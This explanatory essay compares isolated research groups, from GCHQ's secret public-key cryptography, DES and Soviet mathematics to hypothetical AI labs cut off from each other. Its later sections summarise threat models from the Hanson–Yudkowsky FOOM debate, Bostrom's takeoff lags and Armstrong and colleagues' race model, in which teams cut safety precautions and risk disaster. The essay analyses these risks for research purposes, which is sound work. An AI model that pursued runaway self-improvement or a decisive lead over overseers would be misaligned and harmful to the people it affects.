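A research group that lost access to Hugging Face could still read other groups' papers and write to their authors. Some groups have had much less contact. Government cryptographers in Britain and the United States read the open literature but kept their own results secret. For most of the 20th century, Soviet mathematicians needed official permission to publish abroad or speak at a foreign conference. These histories offer some evidence on whether isolated groups arrive at similar methods, and on how well outsiders can judge what they can do.

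### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, which might have to travel by courier. A network of 1,000 people needs 499,500 keys if every pair has its own. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, suggested that the receiver could take part in the encryption, so that nobody would need to share a secret beforehand. He called this "non-secret encryption" but had no practical way of doing it.

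His colleague Clifford Cocks found one three years later. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), the receiver chooses two prime numbers and sends only their product, N, to the sender. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder. If the primes are 3 and 11, N is 33. To send the message 5, the sender divides 5³³ by 33 and sends the remainder, 26. Anyone who knows the two primes can calculate that raising 26 to the 7th power and dividing by 33 leaves the original message, 5. An eavesdropper sees only 33 and 26. Splitting 33 into its primes is easy, but nobody has published a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer when N has hundreds of digits.

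A third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret number while someone listens. Suppose they openly agree to use powers of 2 and to keep only the remainder after dividing by 13. One secretly chooses 4 and sends the remainder of 2⁴, which is 3. The other secretly chooses 5 and sends the remainder of 2⁵, which is 6. The first person then raises 6 to the 4th power and the second raises 3 to the 5th. Both get a remainder of 9, which they can use as a key. With large enough numbers, no one knows a quick way for the listener to work out the key.

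Researchers outside GCHQ knew nothing of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and the method of agreeing on a key in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman presented the RSA system, named after their initials, in 1977.

| Idea | Secret report | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| Encryption with the product of two primes | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
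| Agreeing on a key while someone listens | Williamson, 1974 and 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

Ellis and Cocks clearly came first. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, dates Williamson's second report to the same year as Diffie and Hellman's paper, so his priority is harder to judge from O'Reilly's dates.

The two groups' methods were nearly the same. In RSA, the receiver chooses the power to which the sender raises the message, whereas Cocks always used N, the product of the two primes. An RSA program that used 33 as both the product and the power would turn 5 into 26, as Cocks's method does. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention.

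But the two groups did not discover all the same methods. According to Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the British say they did not invent two other public-key methods, knapsack encryption and the ElGamal algorithm, before academics published them. Shared discoveries are also easier to notice, because anyone can see the match once both groups' papers are public, while a method that only one agency has found and still keeps secret is left out of the comparison.

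### The same mathematics with different uses

GCHQ began to publish its papers in December 1997, more than 20 years after Diffie and Hellman's. The computer scientist Matt Blaze sent a mailing list a link to Ellis's history of the work and called it the most interesting paper he had seen in a while (Blaze 1997, *secret history of the development of PK crypto*). For two decades, anyone who judged GCHQ's mathematicians by its publications would have underestimated them.

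It would have been just as easy to overestimate what GCHQ could do with the method. Schneier on Security argues that people who worked on military communications missed problems that were obvious to anyone protecting business and private messages, and that digital signatures never occurred to them. Yet Cocks's arithmetic already allowed signatures. In the example above, the person who knows the primes can sign the number 5 by raising it to the 7th power, which leaves a remainder of 14. Anyone else can raise 14 to the 33rd power, get a remainder of 5 and conclude that the signer knows the primes.

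Accounts differ on how similar the two groups' motives were. Schneier on Security says that the British didn't see their method as a solution to key management, but O'Reilly reports Ellis's claim that the British had the same motive as Diffie and Hellman. GCHQ was slow to use the idea. In December 1977, Ellis wrote that the agency was considering possible applications and that many people feared impostors would make the method unusable. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, when Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis revealed nothing beyond the remark "you did more with it than we did".

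If capability means what an actor can reliably get done, knowing a method is only part of it. In 1975 GCHQ had a working public-key method and the academics did not. By the 1990s the academics' version was becoming the basis of secure communication on the internet, because thousands of people had been able to read it, attack it and find uses for it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis explains why GCHQ kept its method secret. He says most scientists want to publish first because their work becomes valuable by spreading, whereas cryptography is most valuable when possible opponents know least about it.

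### Differential cryptanalysis and the Data Encryption Standard

Secrecy also misled people about a published cipher. In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM designed what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. The US government adopted DES in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, but not the reasons for its design. Many people suspected that the designers had hidden a weakness in it.

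Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gave a different explanation. Coppersmith had been on the IBM team, which knew by 1974 of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis and strengthened DES against it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

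The attack works with pairs of messages. DES repeatedly mixes a message with parts of the key using exclusive or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. For example, the XOR of 1010 and 1001 is 0011. Mixing both strings with the key 0110 gives 1100 and 1111, and their XOR is still 0011. The key changes both strings but not the difference between them, so an attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

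DES then passes the bits through tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The difference between two inputs doesn't determine the difference between their outputs, but it makes some output differences more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example, 32 pairs of inputs share one input difference, and eight of them produce the same output difference. If all 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would come from only two pairs. DES repeats the process for 16 rounds. An attacker who has a long enough chain of likely differences can encrypt many chosen pairs, look for one that ends with the predicted difference, and use it to work out bits of the key.

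IBM's team made such chains very unlikely. It designed the S-boxes so that no output difference could come from more than eight of the 32 pairs, which limits the probability at each box to a quarter. It also connected the boxes so that a difference must pass through at least 1.6 boxes per round on average. An improved version of the attack needs the chain to hold for 12 rounds, or about 19 boxes. If the boxes are independent, the chain has a probability of at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion.

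Outsiders did not find the attack until the end of the 1980s. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on it in 1988, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated it against an eight-round version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a different cipher. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes an attack that could break eight-round DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and any version of up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key. Biham and Shamir later extended the attack to all 16 rounds, but Coppersmith considers it infeasible because it needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the victim's own machine.

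The public record was therefore wrong about this technique for some 16 years, and Coppersmith corrected the history four years after that. The design choices that people had suspected of hiding a weakness had made the cipher stronger. There was some reason for suspicion, though. An encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, a digital library, quotes an account in which the NSA helped to strengthen the S-boxes but also tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and settled for 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is 256 times easier to find by trial than a 64-bit one. DES was unusually strong against this technique, but weaker than it might have been against an attacker who could afford many computers to try keys. Even a cipher's strength can't be summarised as one number without specifying the attack.

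Publications can at best set a minimum for what a secretive group knows. Coppersmith's paper revealed what IBM had known in 1974, but not whether the NSA had known it earlier. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since then, and Coppersmith chose not to answer. A lag calculated from publication dates would put IBM four years behind the academics on differential cryptanalysis, although IBM's team knew of the attack 16 years before the academics published it.

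### How Soviet and American mathematics grew apart

GCHQ's staff could read whatever academics published, whereas Soviet mathematicians had trouble communicating in both directions. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) describes how Soviet authorities opened letters to and from abroad and decided who could travel. In 1936 a political campaign accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of, among other things, saving his main results for foreign journals. Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals. Even towards the end of the Soviet Union, Moscow's international telephone exchange had only 16 circuits to the United States.

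The two countries came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Americans published about three times as many mathematics papers as Soviet authors overall. In integral equations, though, there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one, and in statistics only 0.06. Borjas and Doran attribute most of this to where influential people happened to work. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in probability that attracted gifted students for decades, including Vladimir Arnold, who opened up new areas of geometry and mechanics. John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same for the topology of manifolds in the United States. Another reason was that Soviet institutions had less money for fields that needed equipment, such as computer science. Lawrence Shepp, an American mathematician who knew Soviet colleagues, suggested that the gap in statistics arose partly because handling sensitive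 data could be politically dangerous.

Soviet and Western researchers differed more in what they chose to study than in what they accepted as true. A theorem proved in Moscow was equally valid in Princeton, but researchers there could use it only if they had read it. In computing, the machines could differ too.

### Setun, a computer that counted in threes

Nikolay Brusentsov and his colleagues at Moscow State University built the computer Setun in 1958. Nearly all other computers used binary digits, which are 0 or 1. Setun used *balanced ternary* digits, which are −1, 0 or 1. Each place is worth three times the one to its right. The number 5 is 9 − 3 − 1, so its digits are 1, −1 and −1. Reversing the sign of every digit gives −5, so the machine needed no separate rule for negative numbers.

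Base 3 also has a small theoretical advantage. Suppose the hardware needed to store a number is proportional to the number of digits times the number of states each digit can take. Representing a million different values takes 20 binary digits, giving a product of 40, or 13 ternary digits, giving 39. In practice, Setun lost this advantage because it stored each ternary digit in a pair of magnetic cores, which could have held two binary digits.

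A factory built about 50 Setuns before production ended in 1965. The design was very different from those of its Western contemporaries, but a binary computer can represent each of Setun's 18-digit ternary numbers exactly with 29 binary digits. It can also carry out Setun's instructions one by one, though more slowly than a machine made for them. The two kinds of machine can solve the same problems if they have enough time and memory, so the choice of base affects speed, cost and convenience.

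### Ivakhnenko's layered networks

In the 1960s, Alexey Ivakhnenko and his colleagues in Kyiv developed a way of training networks with many layers. A researcher might use it to predict the yield of a chemical process from ten properties of the ingredients, starting with a table of past measurements. For each of the 45 pairs of properties, the method fits a formula containing the two values, their squares and their product. It then tests the formulas on data that it didn't use for fitting and keeps the best ones. Their predictions become the inputs to a second layer, which combines them in pairs in the same way. The method keeps adding layers until another one no longer improves predictions on the separate data.

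Ivakhnenko's method finishes one layer before starting the next and uses the data to determine how many layers to build. By contrast, *backpropagation*, the method that trained AlexNet and most later neural networks, starts with a network of fixed size and adjusts all its layers together, by calculating how much each parameter contributed to the error. In Ivakhnenko's method, each layer can double the highest power in the formula, so eight layers of units that contain nothing higher than a square can produce terms up to the 256th power.

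Ivakhnenko described an eight-layer network in an American engineering journal in 1971, in English and in enough detail for a programmer to reproduce the method. Engineers and forecasters used it, but the Western researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s mostly built on backpropagation, and Ivakhnenko's method did not become part of what their students learned.

### Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory of learning

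In Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis asked when success on known examples is good evidence of success on new ones. They found that this depends on how flexible the learner's set of possible rules is. Suppose ten patients have different temperatures, and a rule labels everyone above some cut-off as ill. Such a rule can label the ten patients in only 11 of the 1,024 possible ways. If a cut-off fits all ten patients, that is some evidence that it will work for the next one. A learner that may choose any of the 1,024 labellings can always fit the ten, so its success with them is not evidence that it will label the next patient correctly.

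The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of cases that a set of rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rules that call a patient ill above a cut-off temperature, because a cut-off can label one patient either way but cannot label the cooler of two patients ill and the hotter one well. It is 3 for straight lines that divide points on a page. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that if this number is finite, success on enough examples is reliable evidence for every rule in the set at once, whatever process generates the examples. This makes it possible to say how many examples a learner needs.

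Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced the theory in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971, and an English translation of the journal soon followed. In 1972 Norbert Sauer in Canada and the Israeli mathematician Saharon Shelah independently published its central counting result while working on unrelated problems. Western specialists in probability took up the theory in the late 1970s.

The theory took longer to reach computer scientists. In 1984 Leslie Valiant, at Harvard, proposed a definition of learning that also required the learner to finish calculating in a reasonable time. A few years later, Anselm Blumer and his colleagues proved that, without the time limit, the sets of rules learnable in Valiant's sense are essentially those with a finite VC dimension. Bringing the theory to computer scientists therefore took this proof as well as a change of language. Vapnik moved to Bell Labs in the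 United States around 1990 and helped to develop support vector machines, which were a standard machine learning method for the next two decades.

### Translations that nobody read

American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, so a lack of English versions can't be the only reason for the delay. Borjas and Doran repeat a story from space research. Soviet rockets discovered a radiation belt around the Earth in 1959, and English translations of Soviet journals reported it in 1960 and 1961. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered the same belt, with an "unexpected boundary".

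Citations suggest that this was common. After 1990, Soviet research's share of the citations in American mathematics papers roughly tripled. Even Soviet papers from before 1990 received a share about 40% higher than the earlier trend implied. Their contents hadn't changed, but Americans could now talk to the people who wrote them, by telephone or in the next office. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had asked colleagues about one problem for 20 years before he learned from a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, that Soviet researchers had already worked extensively on similar problems.

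### Copying the IBM System/360

At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet government and its allies in Eastern Europe decided to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360. Soviet institutes had designed several good machines, but a program written for one often wouldn't run on another. A compatible machine could use the large collection of software that IBM's customers already had.

To make their computers compatible with IBM's System/360, Soviet and allied engineers had to reproduce its *instruction set*, the basic operations a program can request and the codes for them. They didn't have to reproduce IBM's circuits, and often couldn't, because they lacked the same components. The first compatible machines appeared in the early 1970s. The decision gave Soviet users a common standard, but it also tied much of their industry to designs IBM had finished years before. The decision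 didn't end original Soviet design all at once. Production of Setun had already stopped, and the BESM-6, a Soviet design with a different instruction set, stayed in production into the 1980s.

The decision also made Soviet and American computers easier to compare. Before it, a comparison required writing the same program twice, once for each machine, and a difference in speed could come from the programmers. Compatible machines could run the same program. Chinese developers' use of Huawei chips is now making hardware less compatible, although DeepSeek still checks its results against Nvidia's software.

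### The break in scientific contact after 1914

Estimating how much isolation harms research on average requires comparing scientists who lost contact with other researchers to similar scientists who didn't. Stories about individual inventions can't provide that comparison. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found one in the First World War, which divided scientists between the Allies and the Central Powers, led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of their former enemies that lasted until 1926.

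According to date stamps in Harvard's library, a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still around 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists soon cited less of the other side's recent work. Its share of their references fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share of work from their own country, a drop of about 85% from its pre-war level. The main cause was probably that scientists hadn't seen the new papers, rather than that they refused to cite them out of hostility, since citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall.

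Research on the two sides also became less similar. Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers using a program that recognises related words. After 1914, titles from opposing sides became less similar by about half a standard deviation, relative to titles from the same country. Removing chemistry, the field most involved in weapons research, hardly changed the result. Similarity began to recover in the 1920s but took until 1930 to return to its old level.

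To measure the effect of wartime isolation, one study followed 8,734 university scientists and compared fields that had depended on foreign research to different degrees. Before the First World War, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from what became the enemy side, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output in leading journals fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on enemy research also produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

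Losing access to the top 1% of papers, judged by citations over the following century, had about twice the effect of losing access to the top 3%. The most productive scientists lost the most output. If the same holds in other fields, missing a few very good papers would hurt an isolated group more than missing hundreds of ordinary ones.

War disrupts research in many ways, so some of the fall may have had other causes. But the result persisted when Iaria and colleagues adjusted for deaths and fighting in each country and for changes in each field on each side. The comparison with scientists who had depended on research from friendly countries, which was easier to get, is weaker evidence. Those scientists' output seems to have fallen about half as much, but with the top 1% measure the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

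### Soviet mathematicians in America

Borjas and Doran studied what happened when contact resumed after the Soviet Union collapsed. About 1,050 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. From 1992 to 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with about 7 for the 29,392 American mathematicians in the study.

If isolation lowers output, contact might raise it, particularly for American mathematicians in fields where Soviet mathematicians were strong. Borjas and Doran tested this by calculating how closely each American's earlier papers matched the Soviet pattern of specialisation, then comparing how output changed after 1992 for Americans with high and low overlap.

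American mathematicians whose research overlapped more with the Soviet pattern published less. Going from no correlation with that pattern to a perfect one reduced output by about 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over 17 years, which is around a third of the average. Real differences were smaller. Even among the ten Americans with the most papers, the correlation ranged only from about 0 to 0.63. A difference of 0.3 between two mathematicians implies a gap of about 0.7 papers over the 17 years, or a tenth of the average. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the Americans' losses, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much.

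This doesn't contradict the findings about 1914, because the war took away reading matter, while the Soviet collapse brought Americans both new ideas and strong competitors for a limited number of university posts and journal pages. In 1991–92, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired mathematics faculty in the United States, and 12% of new American PhDs in mathematics were unemployed. Someone who lost a university post in this competition might stop publishing, however useful the Soviet theorems were. The number of papers also can't show whether the field could solve more problems, such as the one Diaconis had been unable to solve for 20 years.

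### Common problems and common hardware

Isolated AI laboratories are more likely to find the same methods if there are few good ones to find. Public-key cryptography needs a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse, and number theory has only a few well-known candidates. Ellis's colleagues and the American academics had studied the same number theory, so it isn't surprising that they chose the same ones. Mathematics as a whole has far more directions to explore, and the Soviet and American communities gradually came to explore different ones.

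AI research may be closer to cryptography in this respect. Modern AI chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, so a laboratory that owns thousands of them has a strong reason to choose a design made up mostly of such multiplications. Laboratories also want many of the same things, such as working software and correct proofs. If two isolated groups with similar chips both arrived at something like the Transformer, the match might be better evidence about the chips than about intelligence in general.

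However, shared hardware doesn't dictate every design choice. Brusentsov used magnetic cores, as Western engineers did, to build a ternary computer. Ivakhnenko's networks ran on ordinary digital computers. None of these groups was completely isolated, because they had inherited the same mathematics and some news always got through. Their histories therefore can't show what would happen if AI projects shared nothing at all.

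AI capability would also be harder to check afterwards. Cocks's method fitted into a short note, and anyone who read it in 1997 could confirm with small numbers that it worked. A description of an isolated laboratory's training method wouldn't be enough to show how capable its model was. Outsiders would need the model and chips to run it, or would have to pay to train it again.

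## What would change if AI research groups shared nothing

If AI research groups shared nothing, they would have no papers, code, tests, hardware designs or staff in common after some date. They would be much more isolated than GCHQ's cryptographers, who could read academic journals, or Soviet engineers, who could copy an IBM computer. Nobody has observed such a case, so predictions about its effects have to rest on argument.

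In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a closely related question. Hanson expected AI projects that traded parts and knowledge to outpace any project that worked alone. Yudkowsky thought that AI systems with different designs could share very little, and that one project might therefore pull far ahead of the rest.

### Trading parts or working alone

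Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep the main improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had lacked some key insight. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

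In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson applied the same reasoning to AI. New technologies tend to appear in many incompatible forms, including dead ends such as steam-powered cars, and then settle on a few designs as people learn what works. Once designs are alike, developers can use one another's improvements. Hanson distinguished a system's *architecture*, its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the many small features that developers can add or replace separately. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, a project that starts from scratch has to rebuild content that its competitors can buy. The whole industry might then grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead.

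Hanson also described what the opposite view would need. Suppose a project found 20 deep insights into architecture, each of which doubled its system's effectiveness and so helped it find the next. Together they would improve the system by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought even this would be far too little for one small project to overtake the world, and he had seen no sign of such a series in AI research.

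Yudkowsky observed that a chess programmer at the time could get a database of past games, but couldn't buy another program's understanding of chess and plug it in. He imagined two AIs with identical code that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so they need a common language before they can exchange what they have learned. Different designs make this exchange harder, and also make it hard to sell an improvement in one program's code for use in another. He concluded that if AI projects had "completely incommensurable architectures", each AI's improvements to itself, and the further improvements they made possible, would stay with that AI.

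One reply is that clever enough AIs could translate one another's improvements. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to do this would understand AI theory well enough to improve itself, and that the first to reach that point might already have pulled ahead before any trade began. He also doubted that the market would consist of narrow specialists, which he compared to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. A human skill such as biological research draws on many parts of the brain, so he expected that an AI able to replace a human biologist could also learn many other jobs.

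Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor exceeds the others, and Yudkowsky accepted the list. It included leaks, shared standards and mutual dependence, since the winner's suppliers also gain when firms buy inputs from one another. Yudkowsky added that competitors with very different designs will vary more in performance. Both therefore expected isolation to widen the gaps between projects. They disagreed about how isolated AI projects would be, and about whether a project on its own could keep up with everyone else.

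### Later evidence on sharing

Yudkowsky returned to the argument after DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which used no records of human games and became superhuman at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* argues that, on Hanson's view, a single laboratory should not have been able to get so far ahead without components from many other companies. Go is an unusually good case for working alone because, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, it has fixed rules and lets a program generate its own practice. Even then, DeepMind wasn't isolated, since by Yudkowsky's own account its expertise lay partly in using existing ideas such as ResNets, a network design that Microsoft researchers had published.

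*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions in the debate, calls Hanson "the clear winner" on sharing. AI designs converged on neural networks, and largely on the Transformer, so one improvement can help with speech, text and images. Developers also routinely reuse what one network has learned in another system. But the review says Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts that Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import.

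Yudkowsky was also partly right about the insides of AI systems. Developers can sometimes merge two fine-tuned versions of the same model by averaging their parameters, but they usually can't merge language models that different companies trained from scratch this way, because the parameters don't correspond. One such model generally learns from the other by distillation.

Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, still considered it quite rare for a project to keep a powerful technique secret for long. The record since 2008 mostly supports him, but the developers who converged on the Transformer were reading the same papers and using the same software. Their experience is good evidence of how much people share when they can, but much weaker evidence of what a group would build if it were cut off from the others.

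### A race with one number for each team

Models of competition between AI projects often assume that every project's capability lies on one scale. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

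A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every capability, the risk depends on the capability gap, Δ, between the top two teams. Suppose the leader chooses precautions *s*. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to that team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most care the leader can take without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and the enmity is 1, the leader chooses precautions of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

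This result uses the size of the gap between the teams as well as their order. In the model, a rival can make up a lead of 0.3 by giving up exactly 0.3 of its precautions, which gives the size a clear meaning that a point on a benchmark index lacks. But this meaning depends on the model's assumption that there is a single finish line. If one team is closer to an AI that does science and another is closer to an AI that runs factories, each leads in a different race, and Δ has no single value.

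Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less about each other. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, complete ignorance is always the safest case. They think it was close to the real situation in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. An isolated group near the end of a race would probably know more about its own progress, which puts it in the middle row. If two rivals with an enmity of 0.5 stopped sharing information, the risk would rise from 42% to 56%. If isolation also raised their enmity to 1, the risk would reach 67%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing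 technology and merging projects to reduce enmity.

Secrecy can also make the race safer. If μ is 2 and the enmity is 1, the risk is 42% when both teams' capabilities are public and 33% when each team knows only its own. Capability matters more relative to precautions at that value of μ, and a team that knows it is strong has less reason to take risks when it doesn't know that a rival is close behind.

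### Bostrom on lags between projects

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the lag between projects with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thought the takeoff might last days, months or decades. He used earlier races to build nuclear weapons and rockets as a guide to the lag. The Soviet Union, for instance, tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States.

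A six-month lead matters much more if the takeoff lasts a week than if it lasts 20 years. In a week-long takeoff, the leader finishes months before its rival starts, whereas in a 20-year takeoff the leader is only a fortieth of the way through when its rival starts. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades was less likely than a shorter one, and he expected one project to end up dominant unless there was extensive collaboration beforehand.

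Comparing the two projects requires a baseline that both reach. Bostrom used the abilities of a typical adult with today's information and tools. That works well enough if AI reaches human ability in most kinds of work at about the same time, but the models of 2026 outperformed specialists on science questions while they still did poorly at some office work. Which of two isolated projects reached the baseline first could therefore depend on the kind of work. Bostrom's baseline is also fixed, whereas a real project would have to outdo rivals and customers whose own tools were improving.

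### Two groups with separate tests

Suppose two groups have had no contact for 20 years. Both want AI that can develop drugs, which requires designing a molecule and then working out how to manufacture it. Group 1's system succeeds at design 90% of the time and at manufacturing 20% of the time. Group 2's system has the opposite strengths.

Each group's benchmarks would probably come to suit its own system, even if nobody intended this, because researchers like tests that show differences between their latest systems and lose interest in tests where nothing they try changes the score. For example, group 1 might end up with a benchmark of 80 design problems and 20 manufacturing problems, and group 2 with one of 20 design problems and 80 manufacturing problems.

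| Benchmark | Group 1's system | Group 2's system |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's, mostly design | 76% | 34% |
| Group 2's, mostly manufacturing | 34% | 76% |

Each group would conclude that its own system was more than twice as good. A similar reversal occurs in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence when somebody changes the reference machine. Unfamiliar notation could also break measurement invariance, so even two scores on the same benchmark wouldn't show which system was better at design.

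A lag in months would be no more reliable. Suppose group 1 had reached its present level in design six years before group 2 did, and group 2 had reached its present level in manufacturing four years before group 1 did. Each group would be years behind the other in one kind of work. Averaging the two lags would put group 1 a year ahead, which would be wrong for both design and manufacturing.

The lag of Chinese models behind American ones also depends on the test, but the estimates differ by months rather than years. Developers who follow one another's work mostly try to build the same things. They can also copy one another, so a lag helps predict when a follower will catch up, whereas an isolated group might not know that others were ahead.

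### Computing power, prices and finished work

Forecasters often compare AI projects by computing power, adjusted for how well each project uses it. If a new training method reaches the same score with half the computation, they count it as doubling the project's *effective compute*. This requires a common score and a common unit of computation. Group 1's new method might halve the computation needed for design but make no difference to manufacturing, so its efficiency gain would depend on whose benchmark forecasters used.

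Operations could also stop being a common unit of computation. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips need different low-level software but perform similar arithmetic. After decades apart, one group might use digital chips while the other used analogue circuits, which represent numbers as varying voltages. A count of operations on one machine would then have no fixed equivalent on the other. An engineer could simulate one machine on the other, but a slow simulation would make an efficient system look inefficient.

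Some comparisons would survive. An outsider who could deal with both groups could:

- have each system attack a computer network that the other defends;
- ask both groups what they would charge for the same job;
- commission the same drug from both and test the results on patients;
- measure the money and electricity that each group spends on a finished job.

None of these methods requires understanding how the two systems work, but each has limits. Contests among three groups may produce a cycle with no overall winner. A low price may reflect cheap electricity or a shortage of customers. A finished drug doesn't show how many attempts failed, and OpenAI's proofs didn't show its failed attempts either. All these comparisons also require some contact between the groups, even if only through the outsider.

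### Kuhn and incommensurability

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called rival scientific traditions *incommensurable*. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square have no common measure because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn argued that scientists in rival traditions may disagree about which problems are important and what counts as solving them, and may use the same word differently. In Newton's physics, for example, mass can't be created or destroyed, while in Einstein's it is a form of energy. Each side can then defend its theory by its own standards, with no neutral standard that settles every dispute.

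Two isolated AI groups might both publish scores for "reasoning" but mean different abilities by the word. One group might count designing a drug molecule as an achievement, while the other might consider the design worthless until somebody had made the drug.

The obvious objection is that people can compare what theories and machines do even without a common way to describe them. A square's diagonal has no common unit with its side but is still about 1.414 times as long. Astronomers with rival theories can each predict an eclipse and see whose prediction was closer. Kuhn himself later stressed that incommensurable theories can be compared. He named accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standards that scientists share, although they may weigh them differently. The philosopher Donald Davidson objected that Kuhn had explained the older theories well in modern language,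 so the difference could hardly be total.

The objection is strong for much of what people want from AI. Members of both groups get ill, and both could recognise a drug that cured them. The objection is weaker where the groups value different results. One group might want proofs that a person can understand, while the other cares only whether a computer has verified them. Common outcomes would then give only a partial order, in which some systems could not be ranked against each other. Isolation would make comparisons slower, more expensive and less complete, but still possible.

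When Yudkowsky called architectures incommensurable, he meant that they couldn't exchange improvements. That doesn't prevent us from comparing their performance, just as we can race a petrol car against an electric one even though the engine and the motor have few parts in common.

### A job that neither group can finish alone

The drug example shows why sharing nothing would matter even to someone with perfect measurements. If the two steps succeed or fail independently, each group's system has a 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, chance of finishing the whole job.

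| Arrangement | Chance of a finished drug |
|---|---|
| One group works alone | 18% |
| Both work alone, and the customer accepts either drug | 33% |
| Group 1 designs the molecule and group 2 manufactures it | 81% |

Neither system has improved, but the two groups working together are 4.5 times as likely to succeed as either alone. If capability means what an actor can reliably get done, contact between the groups has raised the capability of the pair. If they had learned each other's methods instead, each group could have reached 81% by itself, so sharing methods would have raised each group's capability as well as the pair's.

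The calculation assumes that group 2 can use whatever group 1 delivers. Suppose the handover works with probability *h*. The chance of success is then 0.81 × *h*, which exceeds 18% when *h* is above about 22%. Cooperation would therefore be worthwhile even if incompatible formats caused three-quarters of the handovers to fail. Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect a low *h* when systems exchange internal concepts or code. A molecule is easier to pass on, because its chemical structure can be written on a sheet of paper. Hanson's shared standards would raise *h* further.

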